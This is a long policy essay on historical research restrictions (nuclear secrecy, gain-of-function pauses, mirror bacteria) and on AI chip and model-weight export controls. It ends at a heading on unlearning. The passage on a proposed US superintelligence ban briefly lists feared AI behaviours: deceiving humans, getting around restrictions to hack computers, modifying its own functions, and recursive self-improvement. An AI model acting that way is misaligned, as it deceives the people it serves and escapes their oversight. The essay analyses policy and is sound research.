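The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 defined the field it restricted very broadly. "Restricted data" meant all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material for power. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because the law covers it from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person is a private citizen working at home. The Atomic Energy Commission owned the fissionable material, ran the laboratories and decided who got clearance. Someone who passed on secrets intending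 to harm the United States could be sentenced to death.

The number of stopped projects is a poor measure of how restrictions affected nuclear research, because most of the research continued under restricted access. The restrictions mainly burdened people without that access. American companies couldn't own a reactor until Congress rewrote the law in 1954. Fusion energy research stayed secret until 1958, when American, British and Soviet scientists shared their results and found they had been duplicating one another's work. Over time, the US government narrowed the restrictions, releasing most reactor and fusion science but keeping weapon designs secret.

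Even the design of the hydrogen bomb was hard to keep secret. In 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer with little scientific training, worked out the bomb's main principle from interviews and unclassified sources, and *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, prepared to print his article. Judge Robert Warren blocked it, a rare prior restraint, warning that a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". The order kept the information out of print for about six months, until a local newspaper published a letter that September from another amateur, Charles Hansen, with much the same information. The government then dropped the case, and the article came out in November.

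In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few physicists with new doctorates and no access to secrets to design a nuclear bomb. Within three years they had a credible design. Yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. This is partly because of treaties and alliances, but probably also in large part because producing enriched uranium and plutonium takes enormous plants, which inspectors can look for.

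### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function experiments give a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals. Some virologists do them to learn which wild viruses might start a pandemic, and critics fear that a laboratory accident will start one. In October 2014, after federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and found forgotten vials of smallpox, the White House stopped new funding for some of this work. The pause covered only projects that officials could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or better at spreading among mammals through the air. The government asked scientists with existing or private funding to stop voluntarily, but it could withhold only its own money.

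Of these cases, only the US pause on funding for gain-of-function research has a proper count of the projects affected. The NIH's first letters went to 18 projects. Francis Collins, its director, later put the total at 21, of which the agency had exempted 10. Half of those exemptions were for MERS research. Ordinary mice don't catch MERS, so scientists who wanted to test a vaccine first had to adapt the virus to mice, which fell under the pause's definition of restricted work. The government therefore later judged that nearly half of the paused projects should have gone ahead.

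In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with case-by-case review of experiments that might create an enhanced "potential pandemic pathogen". The review was narrower than the pause, perhaps too narrow. Only a few proposals reached the reviewers in the next five years, and in 2023 the government's biosecurity advisers recommended extending the review to more research.

President Trump's order of 5 May 2025, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, covers research on any infectious agent or toxin if the research could have "significant societal consequences" and seeks or achieves one of seven outcomes, such as resistance to treatment or easier spread. The order ended federal funding for such work in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight, and paused such federally funded work in the United States until a new policy was ready. Violators can lose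 federal life-science funding for up to five years.

In July of that year, *Science* reported that the NIH was suspending dozens of projects, including research on tuberculosis, where drug resistance is one of the main things doctors need to understand. The White House missed its own 120-day deadline for writing the new policy, so scientists faced a pause without knowing exactly what it covered. Restrictions on a field can apparently widen again after they have narrowed.

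### Mirror bacteria

Many of life's molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, but living things use only one. A mirror bacterium would be made entirely of the reversed forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life", published in *Science*, that immune systems might not recognise such a bacterium and that the viruses that normally kill bacteria couldn't infect it. It might spread through people, animals and crops with little to stop it.

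In 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Nobody can build one yet, and the 38 thought it would take at least a decade. They asked scientists not to try unless strong evidence shows that it would be safe, and asked funders not to pay for attempts. The restriction started out narrow, and it doesn't cover research on single mirror molecules, which may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

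Few projects had to stop. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, one of the 38 scientists, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up. It is harder to decide which of the steps leading to a mirror bacterium should also be restricted. A mirror ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins, would be very useful for making drugs but would also bring a mirror bacterium much closer. In 2022 a Chinese laboratory reported making mirror versions of the ribosome's RNA. So far researchers have given up almost nothing by holding back, because nobody was close to success and nobody had customers waiting. We'll learn more about how well the restraint holds when one of those things changes.

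### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, despite the demand for AI companies' products. It hasn't become law. A one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first is a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second is a system able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity".

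The bill would ban such systems permanently. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet department has written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). People who break the law could get 20 years in prison, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty". The sponsors compare this to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

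The most far-reaching part of the bill is a list of six warning signs. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the bill defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of the six, including inside a company. The first is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The others include getting around restrictions to hack into computers, helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

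Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that this covers AI that people already use. Its best evidence is a press release in which the sponsors said that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Lawyers could dispute what counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but "automate" has no such qualifier. The criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

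Casar answered in Roll Call that the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems and that the technology could lead to medical breakthroughs. That is a fair reply to people who think the bill bans every chatbot, but it doesn't help a company whose best model can do AI research. A stronger reply is that the bill covers existing systems deliberately. The sponsors cited the abilities of current models as a reason to act. Under their summary, the new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as launching unauthorised cyberattacks, which suggests the sponsors think some systems already have them.

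Even so, the list is too loose for a criminal law. It could cover a poker program, for example, because bluffing deceives humans. The gain-of-function pause also covered work that officials didn't really want to stop, but the NIH could fix that with an exemption because the penalty was a lost grant. Someone facing 20 years in prison needs to know beforehand whether their work is illegal. The sponsors' definitions don't quite match either. In Grabien's interview clip *Dem Rep. Casar*, Casar described superintelligence as AI beyond people's ability "to control it or turn it off", but a system could outperform people at a broad range of tasks and still have a working off switch.

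Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, shares the sponsors' worries and wants an AI agency. He accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, but thinks a permanent ban by one country goes too far. The bill requires the government to seek international agreements, but the pause at home wouldn't wait for them. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, says banning advances in AI would be "a profound mistake" because it would sacrifice gains in medicine, science and productivity.

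In November Casar proposed a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, which then does the same. Casar thought the bill might attract Republicans. Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026) reported that Representative Ro Khanna was also planning to include a temporary ban on recursive AI in a wider bill.

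This resembles the shift at Asilomar from a worrying technology to particular experiments, and it leaves most uses of AI alone. But a laboratory can't cancel recursive self-improvement the way it can cancel a single experiment. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and that most of the speed-up came from using AI in research and development. The existing bill gives no way to tell when a programmer's assistant has become an AI that builds better AI. Reason points out that the bill uses the phrase "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it. When an interviewer asked Casar how a narrower ban would work, Casar pointed back to that bill.

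### Counting chips instead of ideas

Most detailed plans for halting AI research use a proxy instead of trying to define the research. The proxy is something that officials can measure and that usually accompanies what they want to stop. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) calls computing power the main point at which governments could intervene. Before training, nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do, but anyone can estimate how much computation the training will take.

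A common rule of thumb is

Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where the parameters are the model's weights and the tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Take an invented model with a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens. It needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. If each chip manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the job takes 100,000 chips about five weeks, and they draw roughly as much electricity as 100,000 American homes. With 1,000 chips it takes nine and a half years. A legal limit on operations per training run therefore has something physical behind it that inspectors can find.

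To enforce a limit, governments would have to know where the chips are and what they are being used for. Barnett and colleagues grade the necessary measures by technical readiness. Tracking chip shipments and inspecting data centres get the top grade, for measures that face no technological hurdles. Gathering the chips into declared data centres would take significant effort. Chips that report their own location or limit their own use get the lowest grade, for measures that lack even working prototypes. Most of the plans for a halt that Barnett and colleagues examine depend on at least one measure with this lowest grade.

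These grades measure only technology, so tracking leading researchers also gets the top grade, however intrusive it would be. Defining and banning dangerous lines of algorithmic research gets the middle grade, which seems generous given the trouble the NIH had defining a dangerous flu experiment.

*The Closing Window* predicts that governments would need research rules to restrain progress for more than a few months, because better methods make a limit on computing power less effective. If developers learn to split a training run among small clusters, Barnett suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters and asking internet providers to look for unusual flows of data. Letting a finished model work longer on each problem can also make it more capable without extra training.

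Restricting a cruder proxy takes less monitoring but does more harm to unrelated work. In March 2026 Sanders introduced a bill in the U.S. Senate to stop the construction of data centres until Congress passes AI safety laws. Construction is easy to see, but such a moratorium would restrict a hospital's computing as much as an experiment in AI self-improvement. Barnett and colleagues also describe a worldwide halt to making new AI chips. Rival countries could easily check that the few dozen advanced factories had stopped, but existing chips would keep running, so each month of production before the halt would make it less effective.

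### How far the comparison holds

The biological rules had advantages that AI rules would lack. A virologist needs samples, a secure laboratory and usually a public grant. The NIH could stop a project by withholding money, but the leading AI companies don't depend on federal grants. Biologists in 1974 also had no industry to defend, since Genentech, the first big company built on recombinant DNA, opened two years later. *The Closing Window* predicts that AI companies will lobby against restraint, and they have far more to lose than Berg's colleagues did.

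Nuclear weapons are the closer comparison. Ideas about AI spread the way Morland's article did, but large training runs depend on scarce equipment, as bombs depend on uranium. Advanced chips come from a few factories, and big data centres show up in satellite pictures and electricity records. Arms control also offers a precedent for inspection. *The Closing Window* notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive checks of each other's nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

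The comparison with uranium fails in one important way, because each additional bomb needs more uranium while copying a trained model takes only storage. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Chip controls might delay the first dangerous model a good deal, but they would do much less to prevent it from being copied.

### Four cases are not many

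These four cases are famous ones, not a random sample. Histories of science record moratoriums that involved a conference and tend to omit those that a few laboratories ignored.

The four restrictions did not all work perfectly, but even a perfect record would be compatible with a success rate of roughly half. If only 47% of research restrictions succeeded, all four in a random sample would succeed about one time in twenty.

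It's also hard to judge whether these restrictions worked. No epidemic came from recombinant DNA, but the mouse experiments suggest that none was likely anyway, so the moratorium may have done little to prevent one. No one knows how many more countries would have built a bomb without nuclear secrecy.

These cases are better evidence of how restrictions work than of how often they succeed. They show that a voluntary pause can hold for months among a small group of specialists, and that a hastily written definition can unintentionally cover vaccine research. The *Progressive* case alone shows that a court order cannot reliably contain an idea that amateurs can work out.

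A fifth case could easily change the impression. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit on gene editing said it would be irresponsible to make babies from edited embryos until scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Three years later He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of gene-edited twin girls. A Chinese court later sent him to prison.

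## What export controls on encryption, chips and model weights have done

Export controls are the usual way for a government to restrict an artifact. They require a licence before anyone sends a listed item abroad. The United States has applied them to encryption software, to AI chips and, on paper only, to model weights. Unlike most research bans, they involve licences, shipments and prosecutions that people can count.

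How well an export control works depends a lot on how easily people can copy the item. In the 1990s, an encryption program fitted on a floppy disk, and a good programmer could write another from a textbook. Copying an advanced chip takes a factory that costs around $20 billion and machines that only a few companies make. Model weights are easy to copy, but producing an equivalent model takes a large training run, and running the model takes chips.

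| Artifact | Copying it | Making an equivalent | Using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption software | Seconds | Weeks or months for a skilled programmer | Any computer |
| AI chip | Impossible without an advanced factory | Years of work, plus machines that few companies sell | A data centre |
| Model weights | Minutes or hours | A large training run, or distillation | Dozens of AI chips for the largest models |

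Export controls are therefore likely to work best on chips and worst on encryption, and to work on weights only until someone publishes them.

### Encryption software

Until 1996 the US government classed strong encryption as a munition. American companies could easily export mass-market software only if it used keys of 40 bits or fewer. A key is the secret number that unlocks a message, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. Netscape therefore offered its web browser with 128-bit keys in the US and 40-bit keys abroad. The foreign version had about a trillion possible keys, which was few enough to search. In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French computer scientist, broke a message encrypted with a 40-bit Netscape key in eight days, using about 120 workstations. Less than two years later Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, broke a 40-bit key in three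 and a half hours.

The policy was meant to keep encryption keys weak abroad so that American intelligence agencies could read foreign messages. Software companies objected that foreigners would buy strong encryption from someone else. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products in the Face of U.S. Export Regulations* (1999), by Lance Hoffman and colleagues, reports 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong algorithms. The count is good evidence that substitutes existed, but it doesn't measure how many people used them. Some of the researchers worked for Network Associates, which sold encryption software and had an interest in ending the controls.

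American programs leaked too. Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released an encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries. Federal investigators spent three years on the case and dropped it in 1996 without charges. The regulations prohibited exporting the source code on a disk but not in a printed book, so in 1997 PGP's supporters printed the code of a newer version, more than 6,000 pages, and took the volumes to Europe, where volunteers scanned them back into a computer.

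The US government loosened its controls on encryption in stages. In 1996 it moved commercial encryption from the State Department's list to the Commerce Department's, and it let companies export encryption with 56-bit keys if they promised to add a way for the authorities to recover the keys. Two years later the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that broke a 56-bit key in under three days. In January 2000, while the *Bernstein* lawsuit was still going on, the Commerce Department allowed exports of retail encryption of any strength to most of the world after a single review. Programmers could post public source code online as long as they told the government where it was.

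Export controls on encryption didn't stop anyone determined to get strong encryption, and they are usually remembered as a failure. But foreigners who downloaded an ordinary browser got weak keys by default for years, and most people never change a default setting. The controls therefore probably helped American spies for a while, and thieves as well. They were also hard to undo. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the old export-grade keys, which the software still supported fifteen years after there was any reason to use them.

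### Chips since 2022

In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of AI chips above a set performance, and of the machines that make advanced chips. Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which stayed within the limits because they exchanged data with other chips more slowly. The department restricted those chips too a year later, and Nvidia designed the H20 to meet the new limits. In April 2025 the government restricted the H20 as well, which led Nvidia to write off $4.5 billion, but a few months later it allowed sales again. That December President Trump said Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government got a quarter of the revenue. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a law firm's note to clients,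 says the controls have expanded "albeit in fits and starts", which understates these reversals.

Some chips also reach China illegally, often through diversion, in which a buyer in a third country buys chips legally and then passes them on. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), estimated that smugglers got between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Nobody knows the number much more precisely than that. Prosecutions give firmer but much smaller numbers. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced a case against a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. At about $30,000 a chip, that is about 5,000 chips, or less than 4% of the middle estimate for 2024.

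A Chinese company can also use chips outside China by renting time on them over the internet, in Malaysia for example. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report based on the *South China Morning Post*, puts the foreign computing power that China rents this way at the equivalent of a million Nvidia H100 chips in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. These projections aren't strictly comparable with a count of smuggled chips from 2024, but renting looks several times larger than smuggling. For years most of this renting was legal. The US required a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre owned by a Chinese company, but a Malaysian or American owner could buy the same chips and rent them to that company.

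### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The US Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, restricted this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the sender knows that the data centre will supply a "significant" amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Officials will decide on applications case by case.

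Morrison Foerster explain that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them. This is low enough that the invented trillion-parameter model from the discussion of training caps would take about twelve and a half years to train. Operators can't avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between sites, because data centres that share work over a network count as one. Chinese companies could rent the equivalent of a million H100s without any licence only by using more than 1,300 unconnected data centres.

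The rule still has weak points. It depends on what the seller and the data centre know, so the Bureau of Industry and Security tells them to investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. A shell company with a plausible owner in Dubai could get past such an investigation for some time. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that pick videos for social media feeds. These can run on the same chips as a language model, so somebody has to check what customers use the chips for.

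To prevent diversion, the rule also now requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter files reports. This burdens many honest buyers, such as a university in São Paulo that has to apply for permission because another Brazilian buyer might resell to China.

The government wanted to limit access, and did so by regulating the chip itself. It attached a condition that passes to the chip's new owner and applies again if the use changes. Because a physical chip crosses a border at some point, this avoids much of the argument over whether using a hosted model is an export, which the June order on Claude raised. Other legal disputes are likely, as Morrison Foerster call some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier data centre deals "contestable".

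### What the chip controls did to Chinese computing power

All the estimates of China's computing power show a large gap with the United States. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI use satellite pictures to estimate the capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. They find that it has roughly 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, and project that it will stay far behind until at least 2028. One site may not be representative, since China might prefer many medium-sized ones, but chip production also shows a large gap. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) multiply the number of chips by the power of each and estimate that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia.

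Chinese developers say much the same. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had 5% of America's computing power and that this put it two years behind, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026).

Export controls can't be the whole explanation, because Chinese companies also spend far less. Cheung and Wang report that America's four biggest technology firms put at least $350 billion into AI in 2025, against less than $40 billion for their Chinese rivals combined. A company that can't buy the best chips has less reason to build a data centre for them, so the controls may have caused some of that difference, but nobody has worked out how much.

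Chinese models are only some months behind American ones by most measures, despite a gap of about twenty to one in computing power. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) takes this as a sign that developers under pressure learn to use computing power more efficiently. It says the controls did limit Chinese companies' computing power, but DeepSeek produced highly competitive models anyway. DeepSeek is a weaker example than it looks, however, because it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, the chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rule. Its success shows, at least in part, that the government had set the limit in the wrong place.

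Chinese developers also used American technology. Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, lists smuggled Nvidia chips, rented Nvidia chips, and the answers of leading American models, which Chinese companies used to train their own models through distillation. Parekh writes that in November 2026 the US government and the American labs moved to block all three at once. If Chinese models now fall further behind, that will suggest the earlier controls had too many gaps to test whether controls can hold Chinese developers back.

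Supporters of the controls have only ever promised a delay. FDD (2025), a hawkish Washington think tank, says that controls, if done well, "delay and degrade" China's ability to train and run frontier AI. Just Security, a law and policy journal, accepts that controls may gain time but thinks they can no longer determine who leads in AI, which could easily be true even if FDD is also right.

### Did the controls create Huawei's market?

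The most serious objection to the chip controls is that they forced China to build its own chip industry, which the United States will have no power over. Chinese companies that could buy Nvidia's chips had little reason to put up with Huawei's. Liang told investors that Chinese products were "rapidly dismantling" the advantage Nvidia gets from CUDA, the software that most AI developers use to program its chips. Open weights help too, as Cheung and Wang point out, because Chinese chipmakers can study a published model and adjust their hardware to it, and American export rules can't stop them.

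But Liang also said that it takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's, and that China can't make enough of them. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to improve a great deal by 2030 but not to catch up, because export controls limit what it most needs to grow.

The ban on chips gives Huawei customers, but the ban on chipmaking machines limits how many chips it can sell them. So far the shortage of machines seems to matter more than the added demand. China had also published targets for chip self-sufficiency in 2015, and in 2020 the United States cut Huawei off from the Taiwanese factories that made its best chips. The controls from 2022 onward probably sped up a policy that China would have followed anyway.

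### A rule on closed weights that nobody enforced

The United States has tried once to write a general export control on model weights. In January 2025, during its last week in office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of it concerned chips, but it also created a category of controlled item, 4E091, for the weights of advanced AI models. Companies would have needed a licence to send such weights almost anywhere in the world if training the model had taken more than 10²⁶ operations.

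The control applied only to closed models, so anyone could still publish a model's weights. *The open weight paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, complains that this left most open-source AI outside the system. The rule does look backwards, because a company might have needed permission to store its weights on a guarded server in India but not to post them where anyone, including the Chinese army, could download them.

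The control exempted open models for several reasons. US export law has long left published information alone, which is how the PGP books got to Europe. The Commerce Department also judged that, for the time being, the benefits of open models outweighed the risks. And the control was meant to keep the best American models from being stolen or quietly moved to places where the US couldn't protect them, which is a narrower purpose than stopping misuse by the public. The rule also didn't cover closed models less powerful than the best open one, because there is no point in guarding a model when a better one is free.

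The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. The November 2026 rule on remote access formally repealed it and, as Morrison Foerster notes, removed 4E091 from the list. In the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security states that the Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". The United States has therefore never tested whether controls on weights work. It has no standing rule on them now, but the government can still send orders to individual companies, as it did in June.

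### China's draft controls

China may be the first country to restrict the public release of model weights. Its leading developers publish most of their best models, and in July 2026 President Xi Jinping called for more "open source and openness". But CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) cites a Reuters report from the same month that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The options included barring public release.

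Chinese scholars had already proposed ways to restrict the release of AI models. Cheung and Wang describe a plan that Chen Bing of Nankai University presented in May at a meeting hosted by the country's highest court. Developers would only have to register ordinary open models with the government. Frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls, and models relevant to national security would mostly stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may publish, such as any whose weights could help make the components of a biological weapon.

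On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology published a draft, Announcement No. 48 of 2026 (*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*, 2026), that would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 are in AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The draft excludes technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. The ministries took comments until 15 November. In the meantime, Chinese companies must register before they sell a listed technology to a foreigner, license it for use abroad or transfer control of its owner to a foreign company. They must state the recipient, the country, the purpose and the expected price.

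Xinhua's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a set of questions and answers with the commerce ministry's spokesperson, explains when China's controls apply. A bank in Brazil can use a restricted Chinese model through an API, a website or an app without triggering them. The Chinese company needs an export licence to install the model on the bank's own servers, but the licence can be automatic if the company installs it on its own cloud abroad. Publishing AI technology as open source also qualifies for an automatic licence, which the spokesperson described as more or less "report and export at once".

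So the draft, like the Diffusion Rule, restricts private transfers most and publication least, although publication is the one step that can't be undone. It also doesn't count foreigners' use of hosted models as an export, whereas the US order of June counted their use of Claude as one. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) suggests a commercial reason, since the exemption lets companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad.

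The prohibited list could change this. It includes AI-driven technology for generating and mutating malicious code. The state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the list also includes the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, central government or critical infrastructure. AI-assisted discovery of software flaws is on the restricted list. But a strong general model can find flaws and write malicious code even if nobody built it as a hacking tool. Officials could forbid such a model's release if they decide it counts as malicious-code technology. If only specialised tools count, most open models will be unaffected. CNAS warned in July that nobody can measure dangerous capabilities reliably, and that a model released under a badly drawn rule spreads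 everywhere.

Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, offers a good explanation of why Beijing has not yet done so. Chinese models follow American ones by about six months, so any unexpected danger is likely to appear in an American model first. Officials may think this gives them time to block the next Chinese release. Webster also doubts that fear of dissidents will prompt a crackdown, because the state already watches the Chinese internet closely. A crackdown seems more likely to follow a cyber disaster that people blamed on a Chinese model, or proof that one could help design a pathogen.

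### How quickly open models catch up

Even a perfect control on closed weights helps only until someone publishes an equally good open model. The usual way to measure that delay is to take an open model's test score and find when a closed model first reached it.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used general benchmark scores to calculate that the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The gap is longer in hacking. Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), and in July AISI had estimated four to seven months.

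These figures could be off in either direction. Some developers tune their models to do well on known tests, which makes the lag look shorter than it is in real work. The comparison also uses models that the public can buy, but the leading labs have better ones they haven't released. But an attacker may not need the best model. If a kind of intrusion became possible a year ago, open models can probably do it already, and the lag behind today's frontier doesn't matter.

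We can use the lag to estimate roughly the share of harmful use that "evades or substitutes" in the formula for comparing rules. If the harm from a dangerous model would be spread evenly over two years, a lag of three months gives attackers a free equivalent for 21 of the 24 months, so keeping the weights closed prevents at most one eighth of the harm. A lag of six and a half months raises that limit to about 27%. But harm from hacking is probably greater in the early months, because a new model finds the easiest flaws first and attacks do most damage before anyone has repaired them. This makes the case for controlling weights stronger for cybersecurity than for AI in general. The same figure for biology would be very useful.

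US export controls also can't restrict most of the capable open models, because, as Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, those models are Chinese. If the US stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo, the best open model in the world would still be Kimi, which is Chinese.

### Controls that remain after publication

Khawam accepts that developers lose control of model weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, meaning steps that every user has to go through and only a few suppliers provide. The chokepoints FDD names are access to chips, the networks that link them, advanced memory and know-how about models. Weights are no longer a chokepoint once they're public, but the largest models are useless without the hardware.

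Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI published in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, as is common, it takes up 1.4 terabytes. Just holding it in memory requires 18 H100s, and few people own that many. An engineer at Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, told Cheung and Wang that publishing such a model changes little, because most people lack the computing power to use it on a scale that would threaten China.

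That is true of mass use, but an attacker may need only one copy, and can rent 18 chips by the hour. The November rule doesn't prevent this. Its limit of about 760 H100s lets a Chinese company run some 40 copies of Kimi K3 without a licence, and customers from most other countries face no limit. Chip controls can slow the training of the next model and limit how many people or agents use a published one at once, but they can't do much about a single attacker. They constrain smaller models even less, since some of them run on a laptop.

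Controls could also target the companies that distribute models or run them for customers. Lawfare mentions liability for firms that host Chinese models, and quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying sanctions are "on the table". Such measures would reduce casual use, but would mainly affect businesses that obey the law.

### Hidden use and lost work

Strict controls can also make it harder to track where chips and models go. Tech Policy Press' *AI export controls need a touchup not an overhaul* argues that broad restrictions may push activity to countries with looser rules, weaken companies' incentive to comply and "reduce visibility into where models are actually going". This is convincing for chips, because a licensed sale has a buyer, an address and a serial number that a smuggled chip lacks, and for closed models, because a provider can monitor its own customers. The argument is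 weaker for open weights, because altered copies are already hard to trace. Alibaba's Qwen models alone have more than 100,000 descendants on Hugging Face, according to Cheung and Wang, and a company that feared sanctions could switch to one with a less Chinese-sounding name.

For researchers, a licence requirement on open weights would be close to a ban. Just Security explains that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, which would defeat the purpose of open access, and that the controls would do little about misuse at home. Tech Policy Press adds that many advanced models come from international teams and that people on several continents maintain the shared software. American law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, known as a deemed export. If a rule on weights covered deemed exports, a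 professor in Michigan might need a licence before a Chinese or Indian doctoral student could open the file.

Without published weights, companies and governments would lose the ability to run a good model privately. Banks and armies want models that work offline on secret data and that no foreign supplier can switch off. Singapore's national AI programme built a recent model on Qwen. Developers would also lose customers. A director at Zhipu said in an interview that his company had to publish its weights to enter the American market, because "people just don't accept your API".

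### What trade records leave out

Customs officers, prosecutors and stock exchanges produce many figures about chips, but we can't use them to determine how good Chinese AI would be today if the United States had sold its chips freely. That would require comparing China with an otherwise identical country without the controls. China also differs from the United States in spending, energy, talent and government policy, all of which changed between 2022 and 2026.

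The figures are also hard to interpret. More seizures may mean more smuggling or more inspectors. A drop in Nvidia's sales to China may mean that companies there have fewer chips, or that they have moved their work to Malaysia. US law keeps individual export licences confidential, so outsiders can't see which applications the government refused. Companies also react to a rule before it takes effect. If a Chinese firm buys two years' supply of chips just before a ban, the ban will seem to do nothing for two years.

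The lag between open and closed models has the same problem. It has remained a matter of months while the chip controls grew tighter, which could mean that the controls achieved nothing, or that without them Chinese models would have caught up or moved ahead by now. Similarly, Hoffman's 167 strong foreign encryption products might have existed without any American restrictions, since Swiss and German companies had made encryption equipment for decades.

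The November rule may give better evidence than most because it has a fixed starting date and a numerical limit, and it should hurt companies that rent chips abroad much more than companies that own their chips at home. Researchers could compare the two groups' models before and after the rule takes effect. Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence.

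## Experiments on erasing a capability from a trained model

An export control can keep a model's weights on a guarded server, but it doesn't help when a developer wants to publish them. To publish them safely, the developer would first have to remove the dangerous ability. Retraining a large model from scratch costs far too much, so researchers look for ways to remove knowledge from a trained model, which they call unlearning. (Leaving the material out of training, or confining it to a detachable part of the model, is a different approach.) Early work on unlearning was mostly about privacy and aimed to delete particular records or facts, which is a much smaller job than erasing a whole area of virology.

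### How researchers test unlearning

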